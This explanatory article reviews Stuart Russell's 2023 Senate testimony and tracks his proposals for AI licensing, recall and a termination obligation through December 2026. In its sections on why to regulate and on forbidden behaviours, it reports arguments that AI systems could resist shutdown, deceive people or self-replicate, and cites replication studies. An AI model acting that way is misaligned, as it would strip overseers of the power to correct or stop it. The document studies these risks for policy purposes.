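# Stuart Russell's 2023 Senate testimony on AI and what became of its proposals

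## The hearing and what Russell asked for

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, with Peter Norvig. On 25 July 2023 he testified before a United States Senate subcommittee about how government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He asked for a federal agency, licences, a requirement that companies show their systems are safe before selling them, and the removal from the market of systems that do certain forbidden things, such as copying themselves or breaking into other computers.

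In the decade before the hearing, Russell, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, mostly researched what he calls the problem of control, or how people can permanently keep power over machines more capable than themselves. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, the statement he filed for the hearing, he listed posts with the OECD, the World Economic Forum, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, and mentioned that he had advised the team that first drafted the European Union's AI Act.

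The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". It was the second in a series that began on 16 May, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning.

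Blumenthal, the chairman, wanted to use the hearing "to write real laws, enforceable laws", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Before any witness spoke, he had called for a regulatory agency, licensing of companies that do high-risk AI development, and independent testing and auditing. These included several of Russell's proposals, so a later law that resembles them is poor evidence that Russell's testimony produced it. Hawley worried about whether Congress would do anything at all. He said he had seen a lot of talk in the Senate about the big technology companies and "absolutely zero movement".

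### The state of the rules in July 2023

At the time of the hearing, ChatGPT had been public for eight months. The EU AI Act was still a draft, and Russell noted that the Europeans had needed to write a whole new section for systems like ChatGPT, which nobody had in mind when the drafting began. The United States had no general AI law, only voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained four days earlier, on 21 July, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

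The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contained eight commitments. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to guard unreleased models against theft, to develop ways of marking AI-made audio and images, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, singled out this focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules.

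Russell objected that the announcement listed several forms of unacceptable behaviour but committed the companies only to "give significant attention" to them. He quoted the wording correctly. The companies agreed to look closely, when testing, at biological and chemical risks, hacking, a model's control of physical systems and its capacity to copy itself, but they did not commit to any particular action if they found any of these. His description is still a little unfair, because the passage lists things to test for, not prohibited behaviours. It even allows that some hacking abilities might belong in a product because defenders can use them. Blumenthal made the broader criticism that the commitments were "unspecific and unenforceable".

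### Why regulate

Russell's argument starts from how engineers build AI systems. For most of AI's history, as in other engineering, designers broke a task into parts, worked out the mathematics of each part and could usually predict how the whole would behave. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is instead produced by training, which makes an enormous number of small adjustments to a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable values until the circuit becomes good at predicting text. Anyone with access can inspect the values, but nobody can tell from them why the system does what it does. Russell gave an example of the resulting problems from his own group's research, in which Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player lost to an average player who adopted an odd but legal style. He concluded that apparently superhuman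 performance may be partly an illusion, since it may fail in situations unlike the training data.

Russell also suggested that LLMs may have goals of their own, which would make their opacity more worrying. An LLM learns by imitating human writing. People write for a purpose, such as persuading a reader, winning office or getting someone to marry them, and a system that imitates their words well may pick up their purposes too. His example was a February 2023 conversation between the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which professed love for Roose for pages and would not change the subject. This is the most speculative step in the argument, and Russell said only that LLMs "may be" forming objectives. One conversation cannot show whether a system has a goal or is producing the sort of text a lovesick person would write. But the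 argument does not require proof that LLMs have such goals, because nobody can certify that a system's goals are harmless without being able to find out what they are.

The danger Russell has studied longest is a machine with the wrong goal. He calls it the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. His early example is social media algorithms, which were told by their designers to maximise clicks and, on his account, learned to do so by manipulating users. A more intelligent system could go further and prevent human interference, acquire resources or deceive people, because each of these would help it achieve its objective. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, likewise said that a system may work out that it cannot reach its goal if somebody turns it off. Neither man thought the machine would need a body, since software can already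 send email, order synthetic DNA and hire people.

Russell argued that the law should treat AI as it already treats nuclear power, aviation, medicines and, as food safety experts had told him, sandwiches. The maker of a risky product must show that it meets stated safety criteria before anyone can buy it. For AI, this burden would fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Russell said "so be it" if a provider could not meet the burden and its system therefore could not be sold.

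Russell himself pointed out a central gap in this proposal. Nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten human survival, and nobody had a safe design that the law could prescribe, as it can for reactors. He said the existing methods of training chatbots to behave were so unreliable that a reactor built to the same standard would "explode frequently". He therefore proposed a minimum instead, a short list of things that no system may do. Doing any of them would be enough to rule a system out, though avoiding them all would not make it safe. This minimum is weaker than the principle because a system that misbehaves is withdrawn only after its release, whereas aviation regulators require evidence before an aeroplane flies.

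He told those who thought regulation impossible or too late that governments had managed to regulate other dangerous technologies. He also rejected as "no excuse" the argument developers might make that LLMs have no notion of truth and so cannot help defaming people.

### The proposals

The written statement contains the full list. For problems that existed already, Russell proposed:

- licensing of providers, and registration of hardware, software systems and "possibly large-scale training runs", which he called a prerequisite for effective regulation;
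- compulsory access to systems and data for researchers, where a system deals with large numbers of citizens;
- precise definitions of fairness for algorithms and of representativeness for data sets;
- enforceable standards for labelling machine-made content and for tracing the origin of human-made content, with a rule against showing real people in fictitious events, good-faith satire excepted;
- an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and perhaps better means of proving identity online;
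- a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings.

He added two basic safety requirements:

- immediate withdrawal from the market, possibly with fines, of any system that shows "unacceptable behavior", his examples being self-replication, breaking into other computers and defaming real individuals, with a possible further rule against divulging secret or proprietary information;
- a "termination obligation", under which the provider must have a demonstrably effective way to end a system and all its copies, and must use it on detecting, for instance, self-replication.

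Earlier in the statement, Russell named guidance on making biological or chemical weapons as another ground for removal. He took the termination obligation from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had issued in 2018.

Russell also asked for a federal agency with power to make rules, arguing that Congress could not legislate fast enough to keep up. He wanted an international coordinating body and far more public money for safety research as well. Once provably safe AI exists, he wrote, governments can make it compulsory. He also suggested that computers might one day run only programs that come with a mathematical proof of safety that a machine can check.

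The spoken opening was much shorter. Russell endorsed third-party testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body in a single sentence, as ideas the committee had already discussed, and then made four points:

1. People should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
2. No algorithm should be able to decide to kill human beings, above all where nuclear weapons are involved.
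3. Systems need a "kill switch", and it must operate if they break into other computers or replicate themselves.
4. Regulation should go further than the voluntary commitments: a system that breaks the rules must face compulsory recall, whether its offence is defaming a real person or helping terrorists make a biological weapon.

*AI Regulation*, the text of Russell's opening from his own Center for Human-Compatible AI, differs from the official record. It omits "licensing" from the endorsements and has "removed" where the official record has "recalled". It may follow his script instead of what he said in the room, so the official record is the safer guide.

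Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one recommendation, or at most two, on what Congress should do immediately. Russell recommended creating the agency and removing systems that violate "a certain set of unacceptable behaviors". He did not include licensing or proof of safety before release. He wanted the agency because AI might one day account for most of the country's economic output. He had argued earlier that removal would give companies a strong reason to learn how their products work, since a company could go out of business if it had to keep its product off the market until it could show the fault would never recur.

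People who write about such rules now usually call them "red lines", meaning behaviours that no AI system may show. The phrase does not appear in Russell's July written statement or in the official record of the hearing. Russell (2023) used it a few months later in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, a paper for a Senate forum on 6 December. He applied it to much the same behaviours and said that systems crossing these lines should be terminated and removed. He also asked for proof, before release, that a system would not cross them, which joins the two halves of his July argument more tightly than he had in July. By 2025 the World Economic Forum (2025) was writing of "behavioural red lines" against unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computers and enabling weapons of mass destruction.

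### Where the witnesses differed

All three witnesses wanted binding rules, and all three had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Blumenthal closed by praising "bipartisan unanimity", the senators had heard no witness argue against federal regulation.

Bengio's proposals were the closest to Russell's and in places went further. He wanted licences for people as well as companies, registration of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and a ban, enforced by criminal law, on powerful systems "that are not convincingly safe". He also asked for a treaty, a United Nations agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, and a network of secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. Like Russell, he thought a single American agency was very important, partly because nobody could know in 2023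 what rules would be needed in two or three years.

Amodei emphasized testing. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) asked that new models pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and before release, and proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement body, oversee the testing. He told Hawley he was "very agnostic" about creating a new agency, as long as something happened fast. He headed a company that would have to pass the tests and had already run some of the kind he recommended.

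Amodei and Russell disagreed less than it seems about who should regulate AI, and more than it seems about what should count as evidence. Amodei thought the science of testing was in its infancy and expected at least one system to pass its tests and then prove unsafe, so he too accepted recall. Russell preferred "mathematical guarantees" to best efforts. They also disagreed about whether safety conflicts with innovation, though nobody in the room remarked on it. Russell denied any real trade-off, while Amodei wrote that strict standards might well slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. Amodei's position is more candid, because a rule that keeps unproven systems off the market will keep some off for a long time.

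### Grading what happened next

Five grades describe what had become of each proposal by December 2026:

- *binding and in force*: companies must comply now;
- *enacted but delayed or repealed*: a government adopted the rule, then postponed it or took it back;
- *voluntary*: companies have promised, and no penalty follows if they break the promise;
- *proposed only*: a text exists that nobody has adopted, as with the EU AI Act on the day of the hearing;
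- *no action*: no government or company has taken the idea up.

Conduct under the voluntary grade varies widely, as the White House commitments illustrate. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%. The scores rest on what companies had made public by the end of 2024, so firms got no credit for keeping a promise without disclosing it, and they have most reason not to disclose their security measures. But the White House had set up no mechanism for checking compliance, and outsiders had little else to go on. Nobody formally undid the voluntary commitments, whereas President Biden's executive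 order on AI, which imposed mandatory requirements, did not survive the change of administration.

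## What Russell said about AGI, and how AI developed

Russell's testimony defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension. A footnote excludes sentience from the definition, because a chess program beats a person through its competence, whether or not it feels anything. Russell told the senators that many researchers thought AGI was approaching, but he did not give a date of his own.

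### Whose dates they were

Russell's written statement cites other people's estimates of when AGI might arrive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now thought it was 5 to 20. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, would "not be surprised" by something like AGI within a decade. The investor Ian Hogarth had quoted an unnamed leading researcher who thought it possible "from now onwards". Russell himself wrote only that AGI needed several missing ideas, and that it was very difficult to predict when anyone would find them.

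He illustrated the difficulty with a story about nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, somebody asked Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, whether people might unlock the energy of the atom in 25 or 30 years. Rutherford called the idea "moonshine". The next morning, Leo Szilard read about this in *The Times*, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded only that preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late. One such case cannot show that AGI is near, since experts who dismiss an idea are often right.

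The phrase "just a couple of years away" was Blumenthal's. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told the panel that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was not decades off, but they did not agree. Bengio had said "within a few years or decades" in his opening, and he now repeated that it could take a couple of decades. Russell, who spoke after him, discussed safety research and did not address the date.

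Blumenthal may have been thinking of Amodei, whose "2 to 3 years" referred more narrowly to AI that could supply the missing steps for a large biological attack. Amodei expected truly autonomous systems to take longer, though perhaps not much longer. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, his company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons (Anthropic, 2025, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*). That fits his forecast but does not confirm that a model could supply every missing step.

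Forecasts have shortened since then but have not converged. In October 2026 Hassabis put AGI two to three years away, having said three to five earlier in the year, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports a discussion a month later between two AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil put the chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed about most things. That their dates were still 13 years apart is a good argument for Russell's caution.

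### The claims about capability

Russell gave two design limits as reasons why LLMs were not general-purpose AI. An LLM has no memory apart from its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. It also cannot deliberate for long, because its input passes through a fixed number of circuit layers before any output appears. Both limits still apply to the bare network, but engineers have found ways around them. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can save notes to a file and read them later. A model that writes out its working takes each line back in as new input, so it runs through the layers again for every line. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first widely used "reasoning models", which developers train to write out their working at length. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled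 person a day or more.

Russell's claim about arithmetic became outdated fastest. He wrote that LLMs had seen millions of sums and hundreds of explanations but still could not do multi-digit addition correctly, though he did not say how many digits he meant. In the month of the hearing, OpenAI was giving paying ChatGPT users a tool that let the model write and run programs, which can add numbers of any length. Russell's underlying question was about generalisation. A child who understands carrying can add numbers longer than any in the textbook, and it was doubtful that an LLM could. Whether a network learns to do this is still a fair question, but it has little bearing on what people can do with the product.

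Russell's most demanding comparison was with LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from over a billion light years away. He wrote that there was "not even the beginning of an idea" of how LLMs could manage something similar. He also suspected that an answer that seemed original might blend existing answers from nearby sources.

Two results in 2026 contradicted the blending theory as a general account of what these models do, because neither answer was already in the literature. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which much of theoretical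 computer science had relied. The model found the core algorithm with no human input, according to Anthropic (2026) in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

LIGO is still a harder case than a theorem. Its builders needed vacuum tubes four kilometres long and decades of work on sources of noise, and no computer could check whether each step was right. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a test proposed by Hassabis that falls somewhere between the two. An AI would be given only the science known before 1901, to see whether it arrives at Einstein's papers of 1905. This would require new physics, but nobody would have to build anything.

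Russell also mentioned reports that developers were running out of high-quality text for training. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) later estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that models would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. By December 2025 Russell thought this had already happened. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he told the journalist Whitworth that "we've used up all the high-quality text in the universe" and that LLMs "may have reached pretty much the plateau". The shortage may well be real, but LLMs did not plateau. Developers had found a kind of training that needs little new human writing, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check.

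Russell also expected fully automated online companies "soon", naming trading, lending and services based on language or images. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. In January 2026 Russell told the German business daily Handelsblatt (2026) that a company without human managers was technically feasible, which does not mean that one existed. He also mentioned Klarna, a payments firm that replaced its customer service staff with AI and, he said, rehired people six months later.

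Russell, who had visited China the month before the hearing, said developers there had mostly built "copycat systems" much worse than the American originals, and were "not really that close" in reasoning and planning. That may have been true in July 2023, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best, and published its training method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that by December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models on public sale by about three months. Russell had also argued that China was ruining a fairly good academic sector by forcing it to meet numerical publication targets, but any such damage did not hold the companies back for long.

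### The three missing breakthroughs

Russell thought AGI still needed three conceptual breakthroughs: a design that necessarily gives a system a consistent internal model of the world, a cumulative way of learning and discovering, and a way to plan and manage activity over long periods. He had been describing such gaps for years, telling the Carnegie Council (2020) that nobody knew how to combine knowledge with learning or how to make decisions over long timescales. An earlier podcast, Russell and Chen's *Controlling AI* (2020), also listed natural language understanding among the breakthroughs still required.

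Language was no longer on the list in 2023. Judging by what the systems can do, LLMs had largely closed that gap by predicting text on an enormous scale. This suggests that scale may solve some problems that seem to need a conceptual advance. Russell might disagree, since he doubted that ChatGPT was "answering questions in the usual sense".

The research group Epoch AI published the most useful evidence on what AI still lacked in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The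 tasks and standards are those of one employer, but they resemble ordinary office research more than a benchmark does.

**A consistent world model.** Russell said ChatGPT lacked a consistent model of the world. In one of his examples, it said that an elephant is bigger than a cat and, in its next answer, that neither is bigger than the other. Reasoning models can catch many such slips by checking their own work. In mathematics, developers can also use the program Lean, which rejects any step that does not follow from the ones before. When OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, about 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. No such program exists for a market analysis, and Epoch found that models preferred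 their own output to better human work. Nobody yet has a design that guarantees consistency, which is what Russell asked for.

**Cumulative learning.** Scientists remember what they discover, but an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so its discoveries last only if it writes them down or its developer trains a later model on them. Written records can preserve a lot. OpenAI published a faster way to multiply large matrices in October 2026 and in November a proof that no method can do fundamentally better, as Maier (2026) recounted in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Human mathematicians build on one another's papers in much the same way. In Epoch's research tasks, though, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, which is nearly the opposite of what Russell had in mind.

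**Planning over long periods.** Progress is clearest here. Russell's example in 2023 was Auto-GPT, a project that used GPT-4 to carry out multi-step tasks unaided, and Amodei told the senators that such systems did not yet work particularly well. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and solved or made progress on 372 of them. The model had to organise the work on each problem itself, and it made no progress worth publishing on about nine in ten. A day's work is also far shorter than the decades that LIGO took. Epoch's models struggled to pick out the key findings in their own research, which anyone running a long project has to do regularly.

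### Was he right about scaling?

Russell wrote that adding data and computing power was "unlikely by itself" to lead to AGI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave strong evidence for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Reinforcement learning, which turned LLMs into reasoning models, is an old idea. In his history of the field, Russell traced it to Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s, and he noted that Google hoped to combine it with LLMs in its Gemini project.

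But nobody tried scaling alone, so events could hardly have refuted the sentence as he wrote it. Other claims in the testimony were easier to refute. Russell wrote that the core ideas for the missing pieces already existed, "largely developed outside the deep learning framework", and he doubted that LLMs as they then existed were a good route to general-purpose AI. Developers kept the LLM anyway and added reinforcement learning, tools and long written reasoning, and this combination produced the mathematics of 2026. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Russell was right that scaling needed to be combined with other methods, but he underestimated how far LLMs would go with them.

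### The $14 quadrillion

Russell told the senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called the sum a magnet pulling the field forward. In his written statement, he explained that AGI could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which would take a roughly tenfold increase in world output. He did not show the calculation, which is in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). It assumes that output rises from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year and uses a 5% discount rate.

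A discount rate expresses how much less people value money the later it arrives. At 5%, a dollar due in a year is worth about 95 cents today. At a discount rate of *r*, an extra income of *Y* dollars a year forever is worth *Y*/*r* today. Here the extra income is $674 trillion a year, and dividing it by 0.05 gives about $13.5 quadrillion, or roughly $14 quadrillion.

The calculation assumes that the whole increase arrives at once. With the same extra income, other discount rates and a delay of 20 years give:

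| Discount rate | Value if the income starts now | Value if it starts in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $33.7 quadrillion | $22.7 quadrillion |
| 3% | $22.5 quadrillion | $12.4 quadrillion |
| 5% | $13.5 quadrillion | $5.1 quadrillion |
| 7% | $9.6 quadrillion | $2.5 quadrillion |
| 10% | $6.7 quadrillion | $1.0 quadrillion |

The figure is therefore accurate to within about a factor of ten. It also includes growth that might happen without AGI, since an economy growing at 3% a year becomes ten times larger in 78 years. It measures the gain to everyone on Earth, and AI companies would keep only part of that gain.

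None of this much weakens Russell's argument that the investment of 2023 was tiny compared with the potential value of AGI. He put that investment at $10 billion a month in his spoken testimony, and at $20 billion for the first three months of 2023 in his written testimony. Whitworth's article gives a far larger forecast of £3 trillion (about $4 trillion) by 2028, but even that is 0.03% of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion and 0.4% of the smallest figure in the table. Russell spoke of $15 quadrillion in a December 2025 podcast, according to Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, but the change is too small to matter in an estimate this rough.

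### What Russell said later

Russell was more cautious than the title of that podcast episode, with its warning that 2030 "might be the point of no return". He expected AGI to take longer than the chief executives' dates of 2026 to 2030, because computing power would not be enough, according to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Stuart Russell’s Warning and the Six People Quietly Steering Humanity’s Future*. ChatGPT wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence, though it agrees with what he told newspapers that winter.

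Russell told Whitworth there was a 75% chance that the AI "bubble" would burst, and he hoped a crash might give the world a decade to turn towards safer designs. He still expected somebody to develop AGI eventually. Whitworth had asked him four years earlier how worried he was about AI as a threat to human existence, and when he asked again, Russell said it felt "quite a lot closer". Russell thought the evidence that AI made programmers more productive was mixed, and he doubted that millions of jobs were about to disappear. In 2023 he had predicted substantial dislocation, but only "in the medium term".

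Russell was more precise about what the 75% means in an interview with Handelsblatt. He said reasoning models were closer to AGI than pure language models but probably not close enough, and that new ideas were needed, which he declined to name. His gut feeling was a 25% chance that the breakthroughs would come before investors lost patience. This forecast doesn't give a date for AGI unless one also knows when investors will stop funding the research.

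So his view had changed very little since 2023. He still held that scaling would not be enough and that nobody could say when the missing ideas would be found, but he now credited reasoning models with some of the progress needed. He described them as language models combined with classical algorithms that search systematically through possible lines of thought. That fits some systems, but DeepSeek tried such a search for R1 without success and relied on reinforcement learning instead. The interview appeared on 29 January 2026, about four months before the first of that year's major mathematical results.

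## Forbidden behaviours, recall and the off-switch

At a minimum, Russell wanted a short list of forbidden behaviours, backed by recall and an off-switch. He proposed recall partly to redirect research money. He told the senators that AGI start-ups were receiving about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no government agency could match their spending. He argued that a company that stood to lose all its sales over one violation would spend some of that money on understanding or redesigning its system.

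A system can be recalled for a violation only after somebody finds out about it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal asked whether AI companies should have to report failures, as happens in aviation. All three witnesses agreed, and Russell added that reporting had to come before recall. However, the threat of recall gives a company a reason not to look for violations it would have to report. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, also warned that many consumers ignore recalls. That matters less for chatbots, because a provider that runs one on its own computers can switch it off for everybody.

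### Can a provider rule out a behaviour?

Russell wrote that training with human feedback reduced the frequency of dangerous answers from ChatGPT, "although not to zero". Even a tiny failure rate is a problem in a widely used chatbot. If a system breaks a rule with probability *p* on each prompt, and prompts are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *N* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a fault that occurs once in a billion prompts, that chance is about 63% over a billion prompts. OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, so such a fault would appear two or three times a day.

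Testing could not show that the system was safe either. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a billion, a company would need to run about three billion trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of prompt it had tested.

A strict reading of the rule would therefore remove every large chatbot from the market, which Russell was willing to accept. A looser rule would require somebody to set an acceptable failure rate. Russell did not propose a rate for AI, but he gave figures for nuclear power. He believed that reactor designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since tightened to once in 10 million years.

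The behaviours are also hard to define. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University found that two freely available models could set up a running copy of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. But the researchers had told the models to do it, on a computer provided for the purpose, and engineers copy model files every day. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, set a harder standard by testing the skills a model would need to spread across the internet unaided. The models tested had many of those skills but did not yet pose a credible threat. A law against self-replication would have to specify which of these it prohibited. A law against breaking into computers would need an exception for security firms that do so with the owner's permission.

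Defamation is harder still, because whether a sentence defames somebody depends on facts outside the system. Russell cited a suit over an answer ChatGPT gave to a journalist who had asked it to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT replied that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. The journalist soon established that the answer was false and never published it.

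On 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*. She held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damage to himself. She also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it offered a system it knew could make mistakes. That reasoning is close to the excuse Russell wanted the law to refuse. The ruling does not bind other courts, and Walters had an unusually weak claim because the only person who read the falsehood did not believe it. Still, no government has adopted recall as a penalty for defamation, so the grade is *no action*.

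### Recall in practice

Governments have already taken chatbots off the market for other reasons. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Within days, xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people.

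Both cases support Russell's claim that companies act quickly when they lose access to a market. They give less support to his hope that companies would learn how their systems work, because neither company needed to understand its model better to make its changes. OpenAI returned to Italy with clearer privacy notices and an age check, and xAI added restrictions to its product.

A recall achieves much less once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Amodei told the senators that a provider running its own model can monitor its use, alter it or cut off a user, but that after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands". Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of its R1 model from elsewhere. A recall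 can stop official distribution and may lead large hosting companies to remove a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

The off-switch has the same difficulty. Russell's wording covers copies "created by that system", which seems to leave out copies that people download. But a downloaded model could also replicate itself, and its provider could not stop it. A strict termination duty would therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of any model that can replicate itself. Russell did not ask for that ban. He thought policing the spread of software was "essentially impossible" and looked to hardware controls instead. He also wanted developers to consider whether they should be liable for misuse, comparing them to a company that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much of it in one place.

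### What Europe banned

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans some practices outright, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, and requires that people be told when they are talking to a machine. It also sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that they concern manipulation, exploitation, and social control or surveillance. They include bans on scoring citizens on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions at work. None of Russell's four behaviours is on the list. Most of the bans restrict what companies and governments do to people with AI, whereas Russell was mainly concerned with what a system might do unprompted or for a malicious user.

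Two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 are closer to Russell's idea. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards when such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The bans also put into law a small part of Russell's separate proposal against showing real people in fictitious events.

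European lawmakers chose a looser standard than requiring providers to rule out a behaviour entirely. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so one bad image does not make a system illegal. If users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, including as open source. This rule is workable for today's models, but it drops Russell's demand that a company show the fault will never recur. It also weakens the incentive he had in mind, since a company can comply by installing the same filters as everyone else.

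The power to recall is binding and in force. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the main chatbots, and can order their withdrawal or recall. If a company disobeys, the Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may also request the recall of a general-purpose model itself. In both cases officials decide whether to act, and the company may first negotiate commitments. No jurisdiction has adopted Russell's version, in which a listed behaviour leads to immediate withdrawal.

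The Act's nearest equivalent to the off-switch applies only to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The organisation using the system, such as a hospital or an employer, controls the button. The article does not require the button to stop copies running elsewhere, and it does not specify any event in which someone must press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists other abilities that overseers need under the same article, including awareness of their own tendency to trust a machine too much. This awareness may matter more than the button, because a person who trusts the system will not press it.

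The grade for the stop function is *enacted but delayed*. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council adopted it in July 2026, less than a month before most of the high-risk rules would have taken effect:

| Provision | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
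| Bans on intimate images without consent and child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, including the stop function | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

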